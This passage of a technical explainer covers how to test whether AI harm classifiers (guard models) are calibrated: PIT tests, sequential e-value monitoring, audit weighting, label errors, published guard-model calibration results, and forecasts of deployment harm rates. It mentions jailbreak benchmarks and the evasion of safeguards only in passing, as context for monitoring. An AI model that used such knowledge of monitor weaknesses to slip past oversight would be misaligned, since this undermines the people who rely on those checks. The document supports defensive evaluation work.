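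They also give a formula for the calibration slope, which shows whether predictions are too extreme. The researcher converts each probability to the logarithm of its odds, then finds the slope of the line that best predicts the outcomes. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that low predictions are too low relative to high ones. The number of cases needed depends on how widely the predictions are spread. In the three-group example, predictions range very widely, from 0.0002 to 0.064, so 100 harmful cases would be enough to estimate the slope to within about 0.08 either way. The actual slope in that example is 0.66, well below 1.

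A rule of 100 events is therefore about right for the occurrence ratio. That many events is more than enough to detect a large error that runs steadily from low predictions to high ones, but too few to detect the error of 1.5 in group A. The clinical rules also assume that researchers know every patient's outcome.

### Does a random number of events invalidate the tests?

Researchers disagree about whether the usual tests of uniformity apply to conditional PIT values. Allen, Bhend and colleagues call standard tests "invalid" here because the number of outcomes that exceed the threshold depends on the outcomes themselves, so an analyst can't decide it in advance. They recommend tests from extreme value theory that compare conditional distributions.

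Mitchell and Weale, in *Censored density forecasts*, test such a random subset. They study growth forecasts from central banks, including the Bank of England, which publishes a distribution for the central 90 per cent of outcomes and leaves the rest unspecified. They check whether the PIT values inside the central range are uniform and, separately, whether the right share of outcomes fell outside it. In their simulations with calibrated forecasts, the combined test rejected 2 to 5 per cent of the time at a nominal level of 5 per cent, so the random size of the subset did not make it reject too often.

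Allen, Koh and colleagues follow Mitchell and Weale's approach in their rain study, although two of them had signed the earlier warning. They apply a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the conditional PIT values and a binomial test to the number of exceedances, assuming that all cases are independent.

Under that assumption, the tests are valid. Suppose that 37 outcomes happen to exceed the threshold. If the forecasts are calibrated and the cases are independent, those 37 conditional PIT values are independent and uniform, so a test designed for 37 values raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. The same is true for 12 values or 90. Averaging over all the numbers that might have occurred still gives 5 per cent:

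P(false alarm) = Σ P(n events) × P(false alarm, given n events) = Σ P(n events) × 0.05 = 0.05.

The rain study's appendix derives the variance of the share of conditional PIT values below u when the number of events is random. For a calibrated forecaster, this variance is u(1 − u) divided by the expected number of events, the same formula as for a fixed number.

The warning is justified when the number of events is connected with their severity. This happens if the analyst keeps collecting cases until the histogram looks bad, or if the cases are dependent. For example, a new way around safeguards may produce many severely harmful outputs at once.

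If harmful outputs are not independent, the test can fail a calibrated classifier too often. Suppose 100 harmful outputs come from 25 requests that users sent four times each, with the same conditional PIT value every time. The threshold for 100 values is 0.13, but the plot varies as much as one with 25 values, for which the threshold is 0.26. A calibrated classifier would therefore fail the test about 73 per cent of the time. Counting each request once would solve this problem. When the dependence is less obvious, an analyst can resample whole conversations or whole days instead of single outputs.

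Mitchell and Weale allow for dependence between neighbouring forecasts by estimating how strongly their PIT values move together. False-alarm rates stayed close to the intended level in simulations with such dependence. But Mitchell and Weale tested no subset smaller than about 35 values, the number left after dropping 30 per cent of the outcomes from 50 forecasts.

Testing frequency and shape separately is good practice in any case, because a combined test can weaken the evidence of a clear failure in one of them. For the Bank of England's forecasts of growth two years ahead, the p-value was 0.25 for the shape of the central range and 0.03 for the share of outcomes outside it, but 0.07 for the combined test. An analyst who runs two tests should count a result as a failure only if its p-value is below 0.025, to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5 per cent.

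### When a pass means little

The rain study also shows how to interpret a passed test when events are few. The table gives the p-values for the GEV model, the better of the study's two corrected forecasts. The event counts are approximate.

| Threshold | Events | p-value, severity | p-value, frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 2,400 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| 10 mm | 800 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 15 mm | 400 | 0.83 | 0.04 |

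The severity forecasts fail at 5 and 10 mm and pass comfortably at 15 mm, but this doesn't show that the model describes the heaviest rain best. The p-value of 0.83 at 15 mm, with 400 events, corresponds to a largest gap of about 0.03 between the cumulative plot and the diagonal. If there were 2,400 events, the same gap would have a p-value of about 0.02 and the model would fail.

The fit may be better at 15 mm, since the p-value of 0.01 at 10 mm implies a larger gap, about 0.06, but the test can't confirm this. With 400 events, even a perfect forecast typically has a gap of about 0.04 by chance, so the result is compatible with either no error or a modest one. Reporting the gap with an interval is more informative than reporting that the forecast passed.

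The low p-values should also be read with caution, because the 112 stations recorded the same storms and their values are not independent. If heavy rain came in groups of four stations with nearly the same conditional PIT value, the p-value of 0.01 at 10 mm would rise to about 0.5. The frequency test's p-value of 0.04 is even weaker evidence, because it is one of six tests on the same model.

### Testing as the cases come in

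An operator who gets new labels every week will want to check the results every week, but repeated testing with ordinary p-values raises the false-alarm rate. Testing at the 5 per cent level at five equally spaced points, and stopping at the first significant result, gives a false-alarm rate of about 14 per cent. With ten tests, the rate is about 19 per cent. Testing only once, on a planned date, keeps it at 5 per cent, but a badly wrong classifier then stays in use until that date.

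*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) solves this problem with e-values. An e-value is never negative and averages at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated. It is like the payout from a bet of 1 against the classifier at fair odds. If the bettor reinvests everything after each output, their capital is the product of the e-values so far. Against a calibrated classifier, the probability that this capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The operator can therefore check after every label and reject calibration as soon as the capital reaches 20.

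For a yes-or-no label, a bettor who thinks that the harm probability is q instead of p multiplies the capital by

q/p if the output is harmful, and (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it is harmless.

If p is right, the average multiplier is p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + 1 − q = 1, as required.

Suppose the predicted probability of harm in group A is p = 0.0002, and the bettor suspects the true probability is three times that, so q = 0.0006. Each harmful output triples the capital, and each harmless one reduces it by 0.04 per cent. After 11,600 outputs, 7 of them harmful, the capital is about 3⁷ × 0.0096 = 21, and the bettor can reject calibration. If the classifier were calibrated, about two of those outputs would have been harmful, and the capital would be 0.09.

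The bettor has to bet on roughly the right factor. If the true harm rate were 0.0003, or 1.5 times the prediction, the same bettor would slowly lose money even though the classifier is wrong. Betting on a factor of 1.5 would work, but would take an average of about 140,000 outputs and 42 harmful cases from group A. One remedy is to put half the capital on each bet. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2022) notes that an average of e-values is also an e-value. At worst, splitting the capital halves the winning bet's payoff.

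The bettor can also learn from earlier cases. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* finds which probabilities are too high or too low with isotonic regression, the method of merging neighbouring cases that Dimitriadis and colleagues use for reliability diagrams. Arnold and colleagues instead estimate a histogram from past PIT values and use its height at the next value as the e-value. Their default method starts betting only after ten values, so it would find nothing in the first ten harmful cases.

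In simulations with 360 forecasts, these sequential tests were about as powerful as standard ones overall. They detected errors in the forecast's spread more often than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, but detected bias less often. Much of their power came from being able to stop early. When Arnold and colleagues used only the final capital, the sequential tests were weaker than the standard ones.

Their study of 22 German weather stations shows that a single test at the end can miss miscalibration. In Schwerin, the PIT histogram for one-day wind forecasts from 2009 to early 2014 was close to flat. But by the end of 2011 the capital had passed 10 million, which is overwhelming evidence against calibration. The forecasts had been biased in one direction until then and in the other afterwards, so the errors cancelled in the histogram. The capital fell almost to zero after 2011 because the method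 was still betting on the old bias. A falling capital therefore doesn't mean the forecasts have improved. A harm classifier could show the same pattern if its developers overcorrected an error halfway through the year.

*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) applies the method to inflation forecasts and recommends watching the capital before it reaches the threshold, because a steady rise shows when errors began to build up.

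If outcomes depend on one another and each label arrives seven outputs late, the operator can't multiply all the e-values. Arnold and colleagues instead run seven separate bets, each on every seventh output, and average their capital. The operator can reject as soon as the average of the highest capital that each bet has reached exceeds 20 × e × log 7, or about 106. If the outputs are independent and the bets are fixed in advance, the operator can still multiply the e-values and use the threshold of 20.

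### When reviewers read only some outputs

So far every output has had a correct label. Reading only the high-scoring group C takes 1,000 reviews instead of 100,000, but it finds 28 of the 100 harmful cases. If the operator mistook these for all the harmful cases, the occurrence ratio would be 0.28 instead of 1. Reviewing more outputs of the same kind doesn't help, because the other 72 are in groups nobody reads.

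Random audits solve this by giving every output some chance of review. The chance can differ between groups, provided that the operator sets it in advance and records it. Each harmful case found then counts as 1 divided by its chance of review. For the harm-case comparison, N(x) becomes

N(x) = Σ 1/π, over the reviewed harmful cases with a predicted probability of at most x,

where π is the chance of review. S(x) stays the same, because the operator knows the predictions for all outputs.

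Suppose reviewers read all of group C, a third of group B and a sixth of group A.

| Group | Outputs reviewed | Harmful cases found, on average | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15,000 | 9 | 6 | 54 |
| B | 3,000 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| C | 1,000 | 28 | 1 | 28 |
| All | 19,000 | 43 | – | 100 |

The weighted totals are right on average, but the weights add noise. Each harmful case found in group A adds 6 to the total, so the standard deviation of the total is √(9 × 6² + 6 × 3² + 28 × 1²), or about 20, twice what it would be with full review. The 43 cases estimate the total about as precisely as 25 unweighted cases would.

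Reading 19,000 outputs chosen at random would give a standard deviation of about 23, which is only slightly worse. When more than half of the harm is among low-scoring outputs, focusing the reading on high-scoring ones helps little.

The audit of group A has to be large. The classifier predicts 3 harmful cases in those 15,000 outputs, but there are 9 on average. Seven or more would turn up only 3 per cent of the time if the prediction were right, and they turn up 79 per cent of the time at the true rate. In an audit of 4,500 outputs, the classifier would predict 0.9 cases and there would be 2.7 on average. A test would need at least four cases to reject the prediction at the 5 per cent level, and four or more would turn up only 29 per cent of the time.

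No weighting can correct for outputs that had no chance of review. User complaints are also hard to include, because nobody knows how likely a user was to report a given output. They can reveal types of harm that the classifier misses, but they don't belong in the weighted count unless the random audit also selected those outputs.

### When labels are wrong

Even rare labelling errors can ruin the check. If reviewers label 0.1 per cent of harmless outputs as harmful, the 99,900 harmless outputs in the example add about 100 false cases to the 100 real ones. This roughly doubles the apparent number of harmful cases, and most of the false ones are in the group with the most harmless outputs.

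| Group | Cases predicted | Real cases | False cases | Apparent occurrence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 54 | 90 | 8.0 |
| B | 18 | 18 | 9 | 1.5 |
| C | 64 | 28 | 1 | 0.45 |

The error in group A now appears to be a factor of 8 instead of 3, and group B appears to have an error too, although it is calibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would fail this check badly, because if group A had only the 18 harmful cases predicted, the false labels would raise its apparent ratio to 6.

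A formula can correct the harm rate if the operator knows how often reviewers make mistakes:

true rate = (apparent rate − false-positive rate) / (share of harm detected − false-positive rate).

If the apparent rate of harm is 0.002, the false-positive rate is 0.001 and no harm is missed, the corrected rate is 0.001. If the false-positive rate were really 0.0015, the corrected rate would be 0.0005. Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.001 to within about 10 per cent would take some 100,000 outputs known to be harmless.

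Having a second person check every output labelled harmful takes much less work, with only 200 extra reviews in the example. If the second reviewer also makes mistakes 0.1 per cent of the time, independently of the first, about 0.1 of the 100 false cases would remain on average. But a second check won't remove mistakes that both reviewers make because they misunderstand the policy in the same way.

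Missed harm is harder to find because it is mixed in with the outputs labelled harmless. If reviewers miss a fifth of the harmful cases in every group, the occurrence ratio falls from 1 to 0.8 but the harm-case histogram keeps its shape. If they miss a larger share of the low-scoring cases, the histogram's shape changes too. This could easily happen if reviewers can see the scores and read low-scoring outputs less carefully, so operators should hide the scores from them.

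Operators can estimate how much harm reviewers miss by mixing known harmful outputs into the review queue. If reviewers catch 40 of 50, the estimated detection rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 66 to 90 per cent. Dividing the number of harmful cases found by 0.8 corrects the total for missed cases, but the detection rate remains uncertain even if there are many harmful cases. The planted outputs must also be as hard to recognise as the harm reviewers actually miss, which is difficult to ensure when nobody has seen those cases.

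## Calibration of the harm classifiers now in use

On most benchmarks for guard models, between an eighth and two thirds of the items are harmful. Published calibration errors on these benchmarks are often above 10 per cent. Even a guard perfectly calibrated on them would greatly overestimate the probability of harm in ordinary use, where perhaps one output in a thousand is harmful.

### What the studies measured

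Liu and colleagues tested nine open guard models on 12 benchmarks. For prompts, the average ECE ranged from 14.4 per cent for WildGuard to 28.5 per cent for the first version of Meta's Llama Guard. For responses, it ranged from 11.4 to 28.0 per cent. These figures use the confidence version of ECE, so they can hide errors in the harm probability.

Most of the classifiers were overconfident, and the three Llama Guard versions erred mostly by classifying harmful text as safe. On a set of 1,725 prompts, the first version missed 61 per cent of the harmful ones and flagged 2 per cent of the harmless ones.

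An accurate harm classifier can still be badly calibrated. On prompts written to get around a chatbot's safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8 per cent, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 34.9 per cent. F1 combines the share of harmful cases a classifier flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

Newer guards are better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) introduced LLaDA-Guard, which estimates how probable a text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, then converts the ratio into a harm probability. Its expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.0875 over seven benchmarks, compared with 0.0951 for Llama Guard 3, 0.1091 for WildGuard and 0.1384 for the largest Qwen3Guard model.

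The paper also counts overconfident errors, which are items that a guard misclassified with more than 90 per cent confidence. LLaDA-Guard had a low rate of these errors, and Qwen3Guard's was substantially higher. This measure is uninformative when harm is rare. In the three-group example, every harm probability is below 0.1, so all 100 harmful outputs count as overconfident errors. Their rate is 0.1 per cent, the same as the harm rate, and correcting the probabilities would not change it.

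*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports an expected calibration error of 4.3 per cent for ResponseGuard, a guard for text and images that gives a probability without first writing out any reasoning. A rival guard that reasons first put 99.8 per cent of its scores at zero or one, which leaves an operator almost no room to reduce false alarms by gradually raising the cut-off. When false alarms were limited to 1 per cent of harmless items, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harm.

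*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) estimates from the opening of a response how likely the full response is to be unsafe. To get a target for each opening, the researchers let the model finish the response 16 times and recorded the share of completions that a judge model labeled unsafe. Their ECE compares this share with the predicted risk itself, so it doesn't have the weakness of confidence-based ECE. In one test it was 0.0249, compared with 0.0979 for the best existing guard. But ProbGuard was trained on the same judge's labels, which gave it an advantage. The result also measures only agreement with that judge, so it wouldn't reveal the judge's mistakes.

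Calibration can also get much worse when the format of the input changes. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested guards on records of AI agents at work and on policies that the guards had to read and apply. Every public guard they tested had an ECE above 30 per cent on at least one unfamiliar format. Training a small guard on 1,000 cases, each rewritten in several formats, cut its average ECE on these tests by 35 percentage points.

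### Benchmarks that contain only harmful items

Two of the benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used for prompts, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain no harmless prompts at all. The observed frequency of harm is therefore 1 in every bin, and the ECE of the harm probability becomes

ECE = 1 − average harm probability.

A guard scores best on such a benchmark by giving every prompt a probability of 1, which is the forecaster's dilemma again. This guard also gets a perfect score on the confidence version of ECE.

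Contextual calibration, one of the corrections that Liu and colleagues tried, is meant to remove a guard's built-in preference for one label. The analyst gives the guard an empty text, here a single space, and records the probability of each label. For a real prompt, the analyst divides each label's probability by the one recorded for the empty text, then rescales the two results to add up to 1. WildGuard gives the space a 0.995 probability of being safe, so the method multiplies the odds of harm by 0.995/0.005, or 199. A harm probability of 0.01 then becomes 0.67.

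With this correction, WildGuard's ECE fell from 4.4 to 0.2 per cent on SimpleSafetyTests and from 6.3 to 0.1 per cent on HarmBench. On the OpenAI Moderation benchmark, where 31 per cent of prompts are harmful, its ECE rose from 33.8 to 58.7 per cent. A guard that assigned every prompt a 100 per cent probability of harm would have an ECE of 69 per cent there.

Liu and colleagues concluded that contextual calibration works well for prompts because it lowered the average ECE of five of six guards. That average includes the two harm-only benchmarks. The table shows the results without them (all figures are percentages).

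| Guard model | ECE, all seven benchmarks | With contextual calibration | ECE, five mixed benchmarks | With contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 25.8 | 19.7 | 17.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 20.0 | 20.7 | 22.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 19.2 | 19.9 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 22.7 | 21.7 | 19.7 | 15.2 |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 22.0 | 21.8 | 15.5 | 15.7 |
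| WildGuard | 14.4 | 24.1 | 18.1 | 33.7 |

The method helps only two of the six guards on the mixed benchmarks. Aegis-Guard Permissive also rises from third place to first, replacing WildGuard.

Test sets without harm have the opposite bias. Liu and colleagues collected replies from GPT-4 to a set of attacks, and all nine guards had an ECE of 0.0 per cent on them. The attacks had mostly failed, so the replies were clear refusals that any guard would call safe. One of the seven benchmarks in the LLaDA-Guard study, PHTest, consists entirely of harmless prompts that look harmful. A small guard called ShieldGemma 2B had the lowest ECE there, 0.064, but on BeaverTails, a benchmark with many harmful responses, its ECE was 0.42. (LLaDA-Guard's lead doesn't depend on PHTest. Without it, its average is 0.077 and WildGuard's is 0.088.)

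### Temperature scaling

The usual remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides a model's logits by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. For a yes-or-no verdict, this raises the odds of harm to the power 1/T:

new odds = (old odds)^(1/T).

A harm probability of 0.99 has odds of 99. If T is 2, the new odds are √99 ≈ 9.95, and the new probability is about 0.91. Any T above 1 moves probabilities towards 0.5. The analyst picks the T that best fits a set of labelled examples.

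A single temperature lowered ResponseGuard's ECE from 4.3 to 1.5 per cent. Liu and colleagues found that the gain depended on where the labelled examples came from. Llama Guard's ECE on one set of prompts fell from 28.6 to 26.0 per cent with a temperature fitted to a different benchmark, and to 19.9 per cent with one fitted to just 100 examples from the same source as the prompts.

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) fitted temperatures to six guards and tested them on BeaverTails. For two versions of Llama Guard 3, the best temperature was 5, the highest value in the study, and it lowered their expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.29 to 0.18 and from 0.26 to 0.17. Two guards from IBM's Granite Guardian family already had an ECE below 0.09, and temperature scaling hardly changed it.

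Such a temperature would make predicted probabilities far too high where harm is rare. With T at 5, a harm probability of 0.0002 becomes 0.15. Applied to group A in the three-group example, it would raise the predicted number of harmful outputs from 18 to almost 14,000, when the actual number is 54. The method assumes that a guard's errors are symmetrical around 0.5, which can be roughly true on a balanced benchmark but not when nearly every output is harmless and most low probabilities should stay low.

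### Correcting for the harm rate

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an output is harmful are the odds before anyone looks at it, multiplied by how much more often harmful outputs look like this than harmless ones do. If only the share of harm changes between the benchmark and ordinary use, the second factor stays the same. The correction is therefore

new odds = old odds × (harm odds in use / harm odds on the benchmark).

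A probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9. The odds of harm are 1 on a benchmark where half the items are harmful, but 1/999 when one output in 1,000 is harmful. Correcting for this difference multiplies the classifier's odds by 1/999, which lowers a probability of 0.9 to about 0.009, 0.99 to about 0.09, and 0.999 to 0.5.

A guard that is calibrated when harmful outputs are common can greatly overestimate harm when they are rare. Suppose a guard assigns a 0.9 probability of harm to 90 per cent of harmful outputs and 10 per cent of harmless ones, and 0.1 to all the others. If half the outputs are harmful, it is perfectly calibrated. If only 100 of 100,000 outputs are harmful, it assigns 0.9 to 90 harmful outputs and 9,990 harmless ones, so the true share of harm in that group is 90/10,080, or about 0.009. Across all 100,000 outputs, its probabilities add up to about 18,000 expected harmful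 outputs instead of 100.

The table applies the correction to the 11 benchmarks for which Liu and colleagues list the numbers of safe and unsafe items. The last column shows what a harm probability of 0.9, if calibrated on each benchmark, would become at a rate of one harm per 1,000.

| Benchmark | Items | Share harmful | 0.9 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 2,853 | 13% | 0.058 |
| WildGuardMix, responses | 1,725 | 17% | 0.044 |
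| OpenAI Moderation | 1,680 | 31% | 0.020 |
| WildGuardMix, prompts | 1,725 | 44% | 0.011 |
| XSTest | 450 | 44% | 0.011 |
| HarmBench, responses | 596 | 45% | 0.011 |
| SafeRLHF | 2,000 | 50% | 0.009 |
| BeaverTails | 2,000 | 55% | 0.007 |
| Aegis | 359 | 65% | 0.005 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 100% | – |
| HarmBench, prompts | 239 | 100% | – |

The correction also converts the earlier cut-off of 0.01 to a score of about 0.91 on the scale of a benchmark in which half the cases are harmful. An operator who applied 0.01 directly to the uncorrected scores would block far too much.

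The correction works only if harmful items look the same in the benchmark as in ordinary use, and harmless items do too, which is doubtful. XSTest, for example, words its safe prompts to resemble unsafe ones, whereas most harmless outputs in ordinary use are easy to recognise. The correction also can't change a score of exactly 0 or 1, because multiplying odds of zero or infinity has no effect. Almost all of the reasoning guard's scores are exactly 0 or 1, so it can't correct them.

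### Rebalanced training data

Developers often train classifiers on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, which builds the wrong harm rate into the probabilities. LLaDA-Guard's 40,000 training examples, for instance, are half safe and half unsafe, and the formula for its harm probability assumes that the two are equally common. An operator will probably need to correct its output before reading it as a harm probability in ordinary use.

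In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) measured how resampling affected calibration on five public data sets, using two kinds of models built from decision trees. Discarding cases from the more common class until the classes were equal in size raised the expected calibration error (ECE) on every data set. On census data where the rarer class made up 24 per cent of cases, the ECE rose from 0.022 to 0.123. On a biological data set where that class made up 1.4 per cent, the ECE rose from 0.008 to 0.395, and the predicted probabilities were far above the observed frequencies.

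The paper attributes the second result mostly to the small training set, since balancing left only about 50 examples. It cites a control model trained on a sample of the same size, which had an ECE of 0.397. But that sample was balanced too, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of balance. Balance alone could explain the result, because a model that learned only that the classes are equally common would give every case a probability of 0.5 and have an ECE of about 0.49.

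Adding artificial rare cases damaged calibration less than discarding common cases did, raising the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.052 to 0.061. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* also concludes from independent studies that resampling damages calibration. The odds correction that repairs the effect of discarding common cases did not work when artificial cases were added, because artificial cases change what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is. The same problem could affect guards trained on harmful examples that another language model wrote.

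Recalibration on held-out data with the original class proportions did work. Platt scaling, which can shift the log-odds as well as scale them, lowered the average ECE from 0.061 to 0.021. Recalibrating a harm classifier this way would require a labelled sample with the natural harm rate, or one in which each case's chance of selection is known.

### What the earlier checks would need

None of the calibration results above is a valid check on harmful cases. They come either from ECE and related scores computed over all items, or from benchmarks that contain only harmful items. The closest published figures are false negative rates, which cover only harmful cases but are calculated from verdicts instead of probabilities. They also don't count false alarms, so a guard that flags everything has a false negative rate of zero.

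Together with false positive rates, they allow a rough occurrence ratio. On the WildGuardMix prompts, Llama Guard flagged about 295 of the 754 harmful prompts and 23 of the 971 harmless ones, or 318 in total. Most of its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so their sum must be close to 318. There were therefore roughly twice as many harmful prompts as Llama Guard predicted. On the OpenAI Moderation benchmark, Llama Guard 3 flagged about 516 prompts, close to the 522 that are harmful, but it missed 112 harmful prompts and flagged 107 harmless ones.

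The harm-case comparison would be easy to run on these benchmarks because the guards are open, every item has a label, and most of the mixed benchmarks contain more than 200 harmful items. But the comparison would test calibration only at the benchmark's harm rate, and on a harm-only benchmark it couldn't distinguish an accurate guard from one that always outputs 1.

Scores of exactly zero are a bigger obstacle. If a harmful output has a predicted probability of zero, calculating the ratio of harm found to harm predicted at that score requires dividing by zero, and the harm-case histogram has no place for the output. Rounding can create such scores. Many guards run in the 16-bit number format bfloat16, which has no values between 0.996 and 1. If software stores the probability of "safe" in this format and subtracts it from 1, every harm probability below about 0.002 becomes zero. All 90,000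 outputs in group A would then have a probability of zero, including the 54 harmful ones. Calculating the harm probability directly from the logits, and keeping enough digits, avoids this.

ResponseGuard's design also keeps every ratio finite. Its log-odds always lie between −10 and 10, so its harm probability can't fall below about 1 in 22,000. As a result, its predictions will be too high for any group of outputs in which harm is rarer than that.

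The conditional PIT histogram requires a forecast of severity, but most guards give only a probability of harm, sometimes with a harm type. An operator could get a crude severity forecast from Qwen3Guard by computing the probability of each of its three labels from the logits. However, the middle label partly reflects disagreement about policy, so a mismatch would be hard to interpret.

### Forecasts for whole deployments

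Some AI developers forecast how often harm will occur after release, then compare the forecast with what happens. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the probability that each query in a small test set produces a harmful output to forecast the highest such probability in a much larger set.

Let Q(n) be the harm probability that only one query in n exceeds. −log Q(n) was found to shrink by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold, so the forecasting method fits this pattern to the ten most dangerous test queries and extends it to larger n. Suppose one query in 100 has a harm probability above 0.001 and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.01. Then −log Q(n) falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or to two thirds of its earlier value. Multiplying by two thirds twice more gives a forecast harm probability of 0.13 for the most dangerous of 100,000 queries.

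The main test used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of query-set size and model, 72 per cent were that accurate.

The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time. Jones and colleagues compare this with 50 per cent for an unbiased method and conclude that theirs tends to overestimate. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, and the tendency is stronger than their comparison suggests. A perfect forecast of Q(n) would be too low about 63 per cent of the time, because the highest of n queries exceeds Q(n) with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ.

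OpenAI forecasts ordinary rates of misbehaviour rather than the worst case. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes its method, which replays past conversations with a new model and counts how often undesired behaviour occurs. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), compares predicted and actual rates for 60 combinations of behaviour and model release. For GPT-5.4, the researchers made the forecasts without knowing the outcomes.

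According to a forum version of OpenAI's post, the GPT-5.4 forecasts got the direction of change right 92 per cent of the time when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), a blog summary, puts the median error in size at a factor of 1.5 and the largest errors at a factor of around 10.

The simulation was most useful when behaviour changed a lot. In those cases it beat the simplest forecast, which is that the previous model's rate will continue, in 8 of 11 categories. Where rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, it did so in only 3 of 9. It also beat tests on deliberately difficult prompts in 4 of 4 categories where rates changed a lot and in 2 of 5 where they did not.

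Each of these comparisons is an occurrence ratio for one kind of behaviour. Unlike the benchmark studies, they use the harm rate in actual use. But they test only predicted totals, not whether a classifier gives each output the right probability. The three-group classifier would pass because its total is exactly right. If the same automated classifier labels both the simulated and the real outputs, its mistakes can affect both rates alike and go unnoticed.

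Eshra and colleagues point out that simulation also becomes less precise as behaviour becomes rarer. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 conversations, replaying 100,000 of them has a 37 per cent chance of missing it.
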